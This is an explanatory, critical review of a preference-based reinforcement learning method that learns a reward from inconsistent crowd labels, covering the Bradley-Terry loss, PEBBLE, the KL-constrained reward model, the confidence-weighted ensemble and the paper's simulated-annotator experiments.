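# Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences: learning a reward from inconsistent crowd labels

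## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what conflicting labels do to it

Reinforcement learning from diverse human preferences trains an AI agent on the judgments of many people who often contradict one another. Wanqi Xue, Bo An, Shuicheng Yan and Zhongwen Xu proposed the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2024 (pp. 5298–5306). They note that expert judgments are expensive, so developers turn to crowds, whose judgments are "inevitably unreliable, inconsistent, or even adversarial". With the usual training procedure, these judgments make the learned reward fluctuate severely, which can cause the agent's learning to collapse. Their method keeps the reward model's internal representation close to a fixed distribution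 and weights several reward models by a measure of confidence.

### The training loop

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Someone has to write the reward function, and this is hard to do well. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum reward on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

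Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward learned from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. Every so often the program draws pairs of segments (short stretches of that behaviour) and an annotator marks which of the two is better. In the human experiments with PEBBLE each segment was a one-second video clip.
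3. The program fits a reward model to the labels collected so far. This is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a predicted reward.
4. The policy trains on the predicted rewards, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Then the agent acts again. Its behaviour has changed, so it produces segments that no annotator has seen before, and these need labels too.

### From labels to rewards

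Call the two segments σ⁰ and σ¹. The label is a pair of numbers: (1,0) if the annotator prefers σ⁰, (0,1) if the annotator prefers σ¹, and (0.5,0.5) for a tie. To connect labels with rewards, nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the predicted rewards of two segments into a probability of preference:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}$$

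Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and each sum runs over the steps of one segment. The log-odds of preferring one segment equal its summed reward minus the other's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, as long as the segments are equally long.

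The reward model then trains like any classifier, by minimising the cross-entropy between predictions and labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,\right]$$

Here y(0) and y(1) are the first and second numbers of the label, and the average is over all stored comparisons. For a clear preference, one of the two terms in the loss is zero, and the other is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal.

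Suppose ten people judge the same pair, A against B, and eight prefer A. The average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1−p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins. It is smallest at p = 0.8, where A's summed reward exceeds B's by ln(8/2) = 1.39. At nine to one the gap is 2.20, and at five to five it is 0. The loss therefore still has a minimum when labels conflict, but the more evenly people split, the smaller the reward gap at that minimum. If all ten agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, though implementations of PEBBLE limit the gap by bounding each predicted reward between −1 and 1.

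This is why random errors are fairly harmless in theory. If everyone prefers A but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the labels split nine to one and the reward gap is 2.20. The gap falls to 1.39 at a 20% error rate and 0.41 at 40%, but it keeps its sign until the error rate reaches one half.

With more than two segments, random errors can produce labels that no set of rewards fits exactly. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and 10% of the labels on each pair are wrong. Each pair's labels then split nine to one, which requires a reward gap of 2.20 within every pair. This is impossible because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit puts neighbours 1.63 apart and A and C 3.27 apart. These distances are wrong, but the segments are still ranked correctly.

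The model can also account for labelling errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better segment is obvious. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general form, in which the preference probability P becomes (1−q)P + q/2 if a fraction q of answers is random. This moves P towards one half but never past it, and when q is 0.1 the result stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Fitting the corrected probability undoes some of the shrinkage in the reward gap, so a nine-to-one split implies a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20.

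### Why a few wrong labels can still do damage

The argument above needs many labels per pair, but in practice a pair usually gets one. The reward model trains on that label at full strength, whether it is right or wrong, and can average out errors only across similar pairs. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1%. But researchers try to use as few labels as possible, and experiments on simulated walking often use only a few hundred to a couple of thousand comparisons. With so few labels, a network large enough to learn a useful reward can also memorise the wrong ones. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on filtering out wrong labels, builds on the observation that deep networks first learn patterns that generalise and only later overfit to the noise.

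The agent's changing behaviour makes this worse. Most methods for handling bad labels in ordinary machine learning assume that the data come from a fixed distribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that here the distribution changes with the policy, so old labels cover the new behaviour poorly and too few new labels have accumulated to average out their errors. An agent that maximises predicted reward also tends to drift towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

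Errors in the reward also add up over time. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the predicted reward is off by at most δ on average over the situations a policy visits, the estimate of long-run return is off by at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is the factor that discounts future rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.99, this bound is 100δ. The actual error may be smaller, but the bound suggests how small mistakes in the reward could become large ones in the policy.

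Xue and colleagues are most concerned with a related problem, the reward model's consistency over time. Each round of labelling adds new contradictory labels, the reward model changes to fit them, and the policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing.

### PEBBLE

Xue and colleagues built their training loop on PEBBLE, which already has some defences against an unstable reward, though its designers mainly wanted to use fewer labels.

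Before any labelling starts, the agent explores without supervision. An untrained agent moves at random, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of random movement. PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which gives the annotators more varied behaviour to compare. The bonus is the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour among stored states.

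PEBBLE's underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, also reuses old experience by learning from a large store of past steps. This greatly reduces the data it needs but causes problems when the reward model changes, because the stored rewards come from older versions of the model. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute the reward of every stored step after each change. This significantly improved performance in their tests on a four-legged walking task.

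The last component is an ensemble of three reward models. As Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the networks start from different random weights and are trained on the same set of labels in different random batches. The agent receives their average prediction. Averaging reduces the effects of random initialisation but can do much less to correct a wrong label, since all three networks have learned from it. Xue and colleagues keep the ensemble and change how it combines its predictions.

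Given 1,400 error-free comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. The labels came from a scripted annotator, a program that compares segments by the task's true reward. A scripted annotator that never errs is called an oracle. Even when every label is correct, PEBBLE needs enough of them. When Liang and colleagues removed 80% of the comparisons in a window-closing task, its final success rate fell substantially.

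### What 10% wrong labels do

In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced the oracle with scripted annotators that each had one flaw, such as flipping 10% of labels at random. They ran PEBBLE and an older algorithm, PrefPPO, ten times on each of four tasks, two in locomotion and two with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often performed poorly when some were wrong. Ties and skipped questions did not have this effect, and on the four-legged walking task they led to better results than a full set of correct labels. Label smoothing, which softens every label from (1,0) to (0.95,0.05), barely improved the results.

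Cheng and colleagues later measured plain PEBBLE at several error rates:

| Task | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (episode return) | 877 | 749 | 431 |
| Button Press (success rate, %) | 100 | 93.1 | 22.0 |

These are averages over five runs, and the runs varied a lot (the 749 has a standard deviation of 123). The last column also makes PEBBLE look better than it would with an equal number of labels, because it had twice as many there as at 10% (1,000 instead of 500 on Walker, and 20,000 instead of 10,000 on Button Press). Cheng and colleagues cite B-Pref for the claim that corrupting only 10% of labels can dramatically degrade performance. In their own results for these two tasks, "dramatically" fits 30% much better. At 10% the loss is noticeable but moderate, about 15% of the return on Walker and seven percentage points on Button Press.

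Real people may well be closer to the right-hand column. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) reports human error rates of 12% to 37% in an earlier preference-learning experiment. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function experts had written for the task.

### Noise and disagreement

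Cheng and colleagues count that 40% as errors because those labels depart from the experts' reward, and probably most of them were. But a student might have had a different idea of a good backflip. We cannot tell from the labels alone which it was, and what a learning method should do depends on the answer.

Label noise means labels that are wrong by the standard of a goal that all annotators share. Take an annotator who wants the robot to walk well, but who remembers mainly the end of each clip and so picks the one that finished strongly after a long stumble. Lee and colleagues include this kind of short-sighted judge in B-Pref. The annotator would agree, on watching again, that the label was a mistake. (It is not a random mistake, though. If the whole crowd judges this way, the errors all point in the same direction and a larger crowd does not cancel them.)

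When annotators genuinely disagree, their labels conflict because they judge by different goals. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulate users of a walking robot who give different weights to energy efficiency, steady posture and a regular gait. One user likes an energy-efficient, slouching walk that another dislikes, and both labels are correct. To keep this disagreement separate from labelling errors, they add the errors in a second step, altering 16% or 28% of the labels. They also test the method of Xue and colleagues, which they call RLDHP.

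The cross-entropy loss does not distinguish labelling errors from real disagreement. If eight users out of ten prefer the thrifty walk, the gap is 1.39, just as it was when two people out of ten pressed the wrong button. When the split comes from errors, 1.39 underestimates a real gap, and more labels make the ranking more reliable. But when users disagree, 1.39 is a blend that matches nobody's view, and more labels only measure the split more precisely. An agent that maximises the learned reward will always walk the way the eight prefer and ignore the other two users' preferences, even though they labelled correctly.

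Xue and colleagues write of "diverse" preferences, which could mean either noisy labels or real disagreement between annotators. Their experiments test noise, because all the simulated annotators compute their preferences from the same true reward, with various imperfections added.

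## The constrained reward model and the confidence-weighted ensemble

Xue and colleagues blame the policy's collapse on a reward model that keeps changing as contradictory labels arrive. They write in their 2023 preprint that the reward model "can be completely different" after an update and give a different reward to the same state and action, so the agent has been training on rewards that no longer apply.

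They do not measure the drift, though. A direct test would record the predicted rewards for a fixed set of states and actions after each round of labelling, then check how much the ranking changes between rounds, with and without the method. Their closest analysis compares reward models trained with different constraint strengths, but not a model with its own earlier versions. The diagnosis is still plausible, because the relabelling that Lee and colleagues built into PEBBLE updates the stored rewards but does not keep the new reward model close to the old one.

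### Encoder and decoder

Xue and colleagues constrain an internal representation in the reward model. They reject directly raising some predicted rewards and lowering others, because choosing these corrections could be as hard as writing the reward by hand.

Their reward model has two parts. The encoder takes a state s and an action a and outputs a Gaussian distribution:

$$p(z \mid s,a) = \mathcal{N}\left(z \mid \mu(s,a),\, \Sigma(s,a)\right)$$

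One neural network outputs the mean μ, a list of K numbers, and another outputs the K×K covariance matrix Σ. The reward model samples a vector z from the distribution with this mean and covariance, and a third network, the decoder, turns z into a reward.

The more these distributions overlap, the less the model's rewards for two inputs can differ. The decoder can easily distinguish the inputs if the means are far apart compared with the spread, but if the distributions nearly coincide, it receives much the same values of z for both and must assign them similar rewards.

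### The KL constraint

The constraint pulls every one of these distributions towards the reference distribution r(z), a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi \cdot \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,r(z)\right)\right] + \mathcal{L}_s$$

where L_s is the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss and φ is the constraint strength. If the covariance matrix is diagonal, with standard deviations σ_k, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

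$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right)$$

For a single latent dimension in which the encoder outputs mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82. The shifted mean contributes 0.50 of this and the narrower spread 0.32. With φ = 100, the penalty would be 82 if all inputs had this KL, whereas L_s is only 0.69 for a model that gives both segments a 50% chance in every comparison.

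Xue and colleagues argue that because the reference distribution never changes, it guides the encoder in a fixed direction however much the labels conflict. But it constrains only where the encodings lie, not which input gets which encoding. Suppose the encoder maps good steps to a mean of +0.5 and bad steps to −0.5. After a new batch of labels, it could swap the two, which would reverse every preference and leave the KL unchanged. The decoder could also reverse the preferences, since the constraint does not apply to it. Nothing in the loss compares the new reward model with the old one. The constraint may still reduce drift indirectly, by leaving less room for rewards to differ.

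### What the proof shows

The preprint also interprets the constraint in terms of mutual information, which measures how much z reveals about the input X = (S,A) and is zero if the two are independent. In a formal remark, it describes minimising the KL term as "equivalent" to minimising the mutual information, but the proof establishes a weaker result.

Let p(z) be the average of the encoder's distributions over all inputs. The KL term can be split into two integrals:

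$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\right)\right] = \iint p(x,z)\log p(z \mid x)\,dx\,dz - \int p(z)\log r(z)\,dz$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so ∫p(z) log p(z) dz is at least as large as ∫p(z) log r(z) dz. Replacing r(z) with p(z) in the second integral therefore makes the right-hand side smaller or leaves it unchanged. The result of the replacement is the definition of the mutual information I(X;Z), so the KL term is an upper bound on it. The gap between them is the divergence of the average encoding from the reference:

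$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\right)\right] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\right)$$

The gap can be large. If an encoder outputs mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for every input, z carries no information about the input, yet the KL is 4.5. A small KL term guarantees that z carries little information, but z can also carry little information when the KL term is large.

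*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), which Xue and colleagues do not cite, had already used the same kind of encoder, reference distribution and upper bound. An information bottleneck is a representation trained to keep what helps to predict the label and discard the rest of the input. Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on the cross-entropy plus a weighted KL term. Its error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network, and they credit the bottleneck with reducing overfitting. This suggests another reason the constraint might help with unreliable annotators. A reward model that keeps less detail about each input may be less able to memorise wrong labels, whether or not drift over time is the main problem.

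However, Alemi and colleagues got their best results with a KL weight between 0.001 and 0.01. Above that range the error rate rose sharply, and in a version with a two-dimensional latent space the encoding eventually lost nearly all information about which digit it represented. Xue and colleagues' method uses a weight of 100, which is at least 10,000 times as large as the weights that worked best for Alemi and colleagues.

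### Does a narrower reward range help?

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a large φ is counterintuitive, since people usually keep such a weight small so that it does not outweigh the labels. In their explanation, a strong constraint makes the encodings of different inputs similar, which narrows the range of predicted rewards. They argue that this can make the reward more accurate and stable, since a policy depends only on relative rewards.

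A smaller range of rewards is not in itself a reason to expect better learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If every reward shrinks by a third, the fluctuations between rounds of labelling shrink by a third, but so do the differences the agent is supposed to learn from. The constraint would help if it shrank the effects of wrong labels more than those of right ones, and the smaller range alone does not show that it does.

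The range is also wide enough for the model to fit wrong labels with confidence. On a simulated running task, Xue and colleagues found that rewards ranged from −0.6 to 0.15 at φ = 1 and from −0.5 to 0 at φ = 100. The Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards in each segment, and PEBBLE's segments for this kind of task have 50 steps. If two segments differ by an average of 0.05 per step, a tenth of the narrower range, their totals differ by 2.5, and the model predicts a 92% chance that the higher-scoring segment is preferred.

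The scale of the reward also affects soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains the policy. Lee and colleagues describe it as maximising a weighted sum of reward and entropy, the randomness of the policy, where the weight on entropy is called the temperature, α. The algorithm pushes the policy to choose actions in proportion to exp(Q/α), where Q is an action's estimated long-run value. If two actions' values differ by 0.2 and α is 0.1, PEBBLE's starting temperature, the policy picks the better one 88% of the time. If all rewards halve, this falls to 73%. A smaller reward range makes the agent explore more, which could help or hurt. PEBBLE's settings list 0.1 only as an initial value, so the program probably adjusts the temperature during training, which could cancel some of the effect.

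A better argument is the preprint's observation that predictions become "more distinct" at high φ, with only really good states and actions getting high rewards. This is a change in how rewards are distributed within the range, which affects what the agent learns.

### Weighting the reward models

The second part of the method replaces PEBBLE's plain average of the reward models. Xue and colleagues give model i, out of N, a weight that depends on its KL for the input in question:

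$$G_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{KL}_i(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\mathrm{KL}_j(s,a)\right)}, \qquad \hat r(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i(s,a)\, \hat r_i(s,a)$$

"Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences" argues that a model which knows nothing about an input will output something close to the reference distribution, so a small KL divergence from it indicates low confidence and a large one indicates high confidence. If three models have KLs of 2, 1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The program computes new weights for every state and action, so different models can have the most weight for different inputs.

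The confidence weights apply to reward models, not to annotators. Every reward model trains on labels from the whole crowd. For each comparison, the program stores two segments and a label, but not who gave the label. The method therefore cannot identify a careless annotator or separate two groups who want different things.

The complete algorithm follows PEBBLE's loop with two changes. First, it trains the reward models on the loss with the KL term. Second, for each policy update, it draws a batch of stored steps, computes the weights G and recomputes the batch's rewards, whereas PEBBLE recomputes stored rewards only when the reward model changes. Because z is random, the same step can receive a slightly different reward each time the algorithm draws it.

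### The two parts work against each other

The weights depend on differences in KL, but the constraint pushes every KL towards zero. Xue and colleagues do not work out how small the KLs should be at φ = 100; the calculations below are not in their paper but follow from its loss.

A reward model that ignores its input can output the reference distribution every time and give every segment the same total reward. Its KL is 0 and its cross-entropy is ln 2, so its total loss is 0.693. The best possible model's loss can be no higher. Since cross-entropy cannot be negative, φ times its average KL is at most 0.693, so at φ = 100 its average KL is at most about 0.007.

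When the KL divergences are this small, the weights barely change the ensemble's reward. KLs of 0.02, 0.007 and 0.001 give weights of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.331. If the three models predict rewards of −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, the weighted reward is −0.234 and the plain average is −0.233. Yet Xue and colleagues report much steadier training with their weights than with plain averaging.

A model at the minimum might also learn nothing. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) shows that an encoder that ignores its input is optimal once the weight on information about the input is at least as large as the weight on predicting the label. This is because z cannot contain more information about the label than about the input, so the penalty at least cancels any gain in prediction.

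That result assumes one latent vector per label. A comparison of two segments with H steps each has 2H latent vectors, but the loss uses their average KL, so the threshold becomes φ = 2H (assuming either segment is equally likely to be preferred). Lee and colleagues use segments of 50 steps for locomotion and 10 for robot arms. If Xue and colleagues kept these lengths along with PEBBLE's other settings, the thresholds are 100 for locomotion and 20 for robot arms. Their φ of 100 equals the locomotion threshold and is five times the robot arm threshold, so the loss as written would be minimized by a reward model that ignores what the agent does.

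Noisy labels lower the threshold further. When Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a task of telling zeros from ones, their model learned nothing until the KL weight dropped below about 0.31. With very noisy labels, the threshold could be as low as 0.002. By this argument, the constraint should be weaker when the crowd's annotators are unreliable.

But the trained reward models did not ignore their inputs, since agents that learned from them came close to the oracle's performance on several tasks. Training must therefore have produced something other than the minimum of the published loss. Scaling is probably the best explanation. If the code averages the KL over the K latent dimensions instead of summing it, the effective φ is 100/K. With 64 dimensions, for example, φ would be about 1.6, and the bound on the average KL would rise from 0.007 to 0.44, large enough for the weights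 to differ noticeably.

Training may also stop well short of the minimum, although a penalty this large should bring the KL down early. Or the code may pass the encoder's mean to the decoder instead of a random sample. The decoder could then amplify tiny differences between means, so the model could learn even at a very small KL. This would explain why the agents succeeded but not why the weighting helped, because the bound of 0.007 would still hold.

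The KL could also be concentrated on a few inputs. With an average of 0.007, up to 1% of inputs could have a KL of 0.7 or more, and a KL of 0.7 would give a model half the total weight if the other two models' KLs were near zero. Finally, the bound applies to the inputs in the loss, which come from labelled segments if the program computes the KL on the same batches as the cross-entropy. But the program also computes weights for stored steps from behaviour that no annotator has compared, where the KL might be much larger.

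Reading the code would resolve most of this, but the paper does not link to any, and no public repository is easy to find. Kim and colleagues wrote their own version for their 2026 comparison, with both the KL penalty and the KL-based weights. They do not report their value of φ, so their version does not show which scaling makes the method work.

### Confidence and correctness

Even if the weights do differ, a large KL means only that a model's encoding of an input is far from the reference distribution. The formula includes neither the label nor the true reward. If one of the three models has memorised a wrong label and the other two have not, its encoding of that segment may well be the farthest from the reference, and the weighting would then give that model the most weight. Xue and colleagues introduced the ensemble partly to reduce the influence of outliers, but in this case the weighting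 would increase it.

A model can also have a large KL when its encoding carries no information about the input. The encoder with mean 3 for every input has a KL of 4.5, which would give it about 90 times the weight of a model that matches the reference, though the two are equally uninformative. The constraint discourages such offsets on the inputs it covers. The loss doesn't make the encoder return to the reference on unfamiliar behaviour, so a large KL there could reflect a lack of relevant training.

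The weighting could still work if most of the KL comes from easy patterns, which many labels support. All the models would then be most distinctive where the evidence is strongest, and the one that had learned the pattern best would get the most weight. This is easy to check with simulated annotators, because the true reward is known. One could count how often the model with the largest KL correctly ranks pairs of segments held out from training, compared with the other two models. Xue and colleagues instead compare the resulting agents, which shows whether the weighting improved training but not whether KL measures confidence.

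## The experiments on simulated locomotion and robot arms

Xue and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations: Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, which use two-legged bodies, and Quadruped-walk, which uses a four-legged one. The other three are robot-arm tasks from Meta-world: Button Press, Hammer (driving in a nail) and Sweep Into (pushing an object into a hole). The agent never sees the true reward, but the experimenters use it for scoring. They scored locomotion agents by total reward per episode, at most 1,000, and robot-arm agents by success rate.

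The experiments compared three set-ups on each task: PEBBLE with an oracle, PEBBLE with a crowd of 100 imperfect scripted annotators, and PEBBLE with the crowd and the new method. The oracle run shows how much performance the new method could recover. Each labelling session covered 256 pairs of segments, picked uniformly at random. The constraint strength φ was 100 on every task, and each result is an average over five runs.

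### The simulated crowd

The annotators follow a formula from *B-Pref*. An annotator first scores each segment by adding up the true rewards r of its H steps, with earlier steps discounted by a factor γ:

$$R(\sigma) = r_H + \gamma\, r_{H-1} + \gamma^2\, r_{H-2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\, r_1$$

The probability of preferring σ¹ then depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

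This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra parameters, β and γ. Two more describe slips and ties:

| Parameter | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β | How reliably the annotator picks the higher-scoring segment (0 is random, ∞ is always) | 1, 5 or ∞ |
| γ | How much the earlier steps count (below 1, the end of the clip counts most) | 0.8 to 1 |
| ε | The chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake | 0 to 0.2 |
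| δ | The largest difference in total reward that the annotator calls a tie | 0 to 0.2 |

Xue and colleagues drew these values at random for each annotator, and a randomly chosen annotator answered each question.

For an annotator with β = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and two segments whose total rewards differ by 2, the formula gives a probability of e²/(1+e²), or 0.88, that the annotator prefers the better segment. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers this to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80. An annotator with β = ∞ and the same flip rate would choose the better segment 90% of the time.

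At γ = 0.8, the last step has weight 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. In a 50-step segment, the length PEBBLE uses for locomotion, the last five steps carry 67% of the total weight and the last ten carry 89%.

A low γ also makes most annotators' choices more random, because the weights add up to 5 at γ = 0.8 instead of 50 at γ = 1. Suppose one segment is better by 0.05 at every step. With β = 1 and no flips, an annotator with γ = 1 picks it 92% of the time, and one with γ = 0.8 picks it 56% of the time. Only annotators with β = ∞ are unaffected.

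The same parameters make the simulated annotators more reliable on the robot arm than in locomotion. Meta-world's reward runs from 0 to 10 per step, according to *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whereas a locomotion step earns at most 1. If one segment's reward exceeds another's by 5% of the maximum, the gap is 0.05 per step in locomotion and 0.5 in Meta-world. With a gap of 0.5 over PEBBLE's ten-step segments, even the annotator with β = 1 and γ = 0.8 picks the better segment 90% of the time. The locomotion and robot-arm results therefore probably reflect different amounts of label noise.

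The option to declare a tie hardly matters because the thresholds are so small. Xue and colleagues' largest threshold, 0.2, is 0.2% of the maximum total reward for a ten-step robot-arm segment and 0.4% for a 50-step locomotion segment. Their annotators therefore pick a winner even between nearly equal segments, where they are most likely to be wrong. By comparison, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* counts two 25-step Meta-world segments as tied if their total rewards differ by less than 12.5, which is 5% of the maximum.

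Xue and colleagues cite adversarial annotators as one reason for the method, but their crowd includes none, since no annotator flips more than 20% of answers.

### Results on the six tasks

On Walker, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with oracle labels and about half that with crowd labels. The new method recovered almost all of that loss, and it also came close to the oracle result on Cheetah. The most striking result is on Quadruped, where plain PEBBLE never learned a usable gait from crowd labels but the new method was near-optimal.

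On the robot arm, the method brought the success rate nearly back to the oracle's in Button Press and Hammer, but recovered only part of the loss in Sweep Into. Xue and colleagues call that improvement "non-trivial" and don't discuss why the task was harder. They report most of these results as learning curves, with few final scores.

Plain PEBBLE is damaged more on Walker than would be expected from the flips alone. The flip rates average 10%, and in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, 10% wrong labels reduced PEBBLE's return on this task by about 15%, while 30% halved it. The number of labels may explain some of the difference, but the randomness from β and the short-sightedness from γ probably added many more wrong labels. Xue and colleagues do not report what share of the crowd's labels was wrong, although they could have counted it.

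### Which parts of the method matter

Raising the constraint strength φ helped on all six tasks. On Cheetah the score was about 200 at φ = 1, 400 at φ = 10 and nearly 600 at φ = 100. This is good evidence that the constraint strength matters, but Xue and colleagues describe no runs above φ = 100, where the score might have kept rising, or at φ = 0. The missing run at φ = 0 is the bigger problem because their encoder passes a random sample to the decoder, which adds noise to the reward. Without that run, or one with an ordinary reward model of the same size, we can't tell whether a strong constraint counters the crowd's errors or merely limits harm from the encoder.

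Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences bases its finding that a high φ narrows the range of rewards on 100,000 state-action pairs collected at different stages of Cheetah training. It also plots the latent vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, and the pattern is more compact at high φ. But the KL term is designed to pull the encodings together, so this mostly confirms that the constraint is active. It would have been more useful to check how well the predicted rewards for those 100,000 pairs matched the true rewards, which the simulator provides.

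The paper tests the ensemble only on Walker, where a single reward model did clearly worse than several. Replacing the KL-based weights with a plain average led to "severe fluctuations" during training, while the weighted version was much steadier.

This comparison is awkward for the paper's explanation. The constraint is supposed to keep the reward consistent over time, and the averaging run presumably had it too, at the same φ = 100. If so, the constraint did not stabilise training on its own, and the weights did much of the work. Yet under the published loss, the weights should be almost equal at φ = 100. One task with five runs is also thin evidence for a claim about stability, given how much reinforcement learning varies from run to run. (Lee and colleagues used ten.)

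The last test varied the number of annotators on Cheetah. With a single imperfect annotator, both PEBBLE and the new method fell short of the oracle. The new method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and by a larger margin with 100. Xue and colleagues conclude that their method suits diverse preferences.

But the number of annotators also affects how much the result depends on chance. A single annotator might flip almost no answers or almost 20%, and might have β = ∞ or β = 1. These differences average out in a crowd of 100. Unless the experimenters drew a new annotator for each of the five runs, the one-annotator result comes from one simulated person, who may have been unusually good or bad.

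It is also unclear what "diverse" means here, because the method does not record who gave each label. Training the reward model on labels from 100 annotators taking random turns is equivalent to training it on labels from one annotator whose β, γ, ε and δ change with every question. A better test would compare the mixed crowd with 100 identical annotators who make the same share of mistakes. If the method's advantage over PEBBLE were just as large with the identical crowd, diversity would not be the reason for it.

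### Gaps in the comparison

All 100 annotators judge by the same true reward, so the closest they come to genuine disagreement is through differences in γ. An annotator with γ = 1 and one with γ = 0.8 may consistently pick different winners when one clip starts badly and ends well. But both want the robot to do the same thing, and the final score assumes that this is the right thing. If half the crowd wanted a fast gait and the other half a smooth one, there would be no single true return to measure, and these results don't show how the agent would walk.

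No experiment tests the new method with the oracle's labels. If the new reward model also improved learning from perfect labels, some of its advantage over PEBBLE would not come from handling unreliable annotators. This control would have taken little extra work, since the method and the oracle were both already in place.

Xue and colleagues also do not compare their method with any other technique for handling wrong labels, not even the label smoothing that Lee and colleagues had tried in B-Pref. Their results show that the method is better than PEBBLE alone, which is a weak baseline because it has no specific defence against wrong labels.

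The paper also doesn't give the total number of labels. It reports 256 pairs per session but not the number of sessions. At that rate, the 1,400 comparisons in PEBBLE's own locomotion tests would fill between five and six sessions. The total matters because random errors average out as labels accumulate, so a method that helps a lot with 1,000 labels could make little difference with 20,000.

### How closely scripts resemble people

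These experiments used scripted annotators instead of people. Lee and colleagues designed the annotators because testing algorithms on people is slow, but acknowledged that each simulated flaw on its own "may not exactly model real human behavior". Xue and colleagues combine several flaws in each annotator, which is more realistic. However, every flaw is still a distortion of the task's reward function, and people may not judge by that function at all.

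*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) compared human labels with those of a script that always picks the segment with the higher task reward. It reported that disagreement was "quite high across all tasks" and warned that testing on scripted labels can be misleading. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the researchers did the labelling themselves and knew the tasks well. In one example, the script prefers a simulated ant that has flipped over but is nearer to the goal, while the human prefers the other ant. The written instructions told labellers to mark down falls and abnormal walking, even if the robot had travelled further.

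These differences affected what agents learned. Kim, Park and colleagues trained agents offline, on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They tested a simple reward model that, like PEBBLE's, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Agents trained with this model on four locomotion datasets averaged 80 with scripted labels and 62 with human ones, where 100 is expert performance. Most of the drop came from one dataset for a one-legged hopper, where the score fell from 63 to 12 and varied widely between runs. On the two walker datasets, human labels worked about as well as scripted ones.

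Their own model, which takes earlier steps into account and weights some steps more than others, averaged 80 with scripted labels and 84 with human ones. So the human labels contained useful information that the simple model failed to use. Xue and colleagues' reward model also scores one step at a time, so it might have the same problem with real annotators, and protection against random errors would not fix it.

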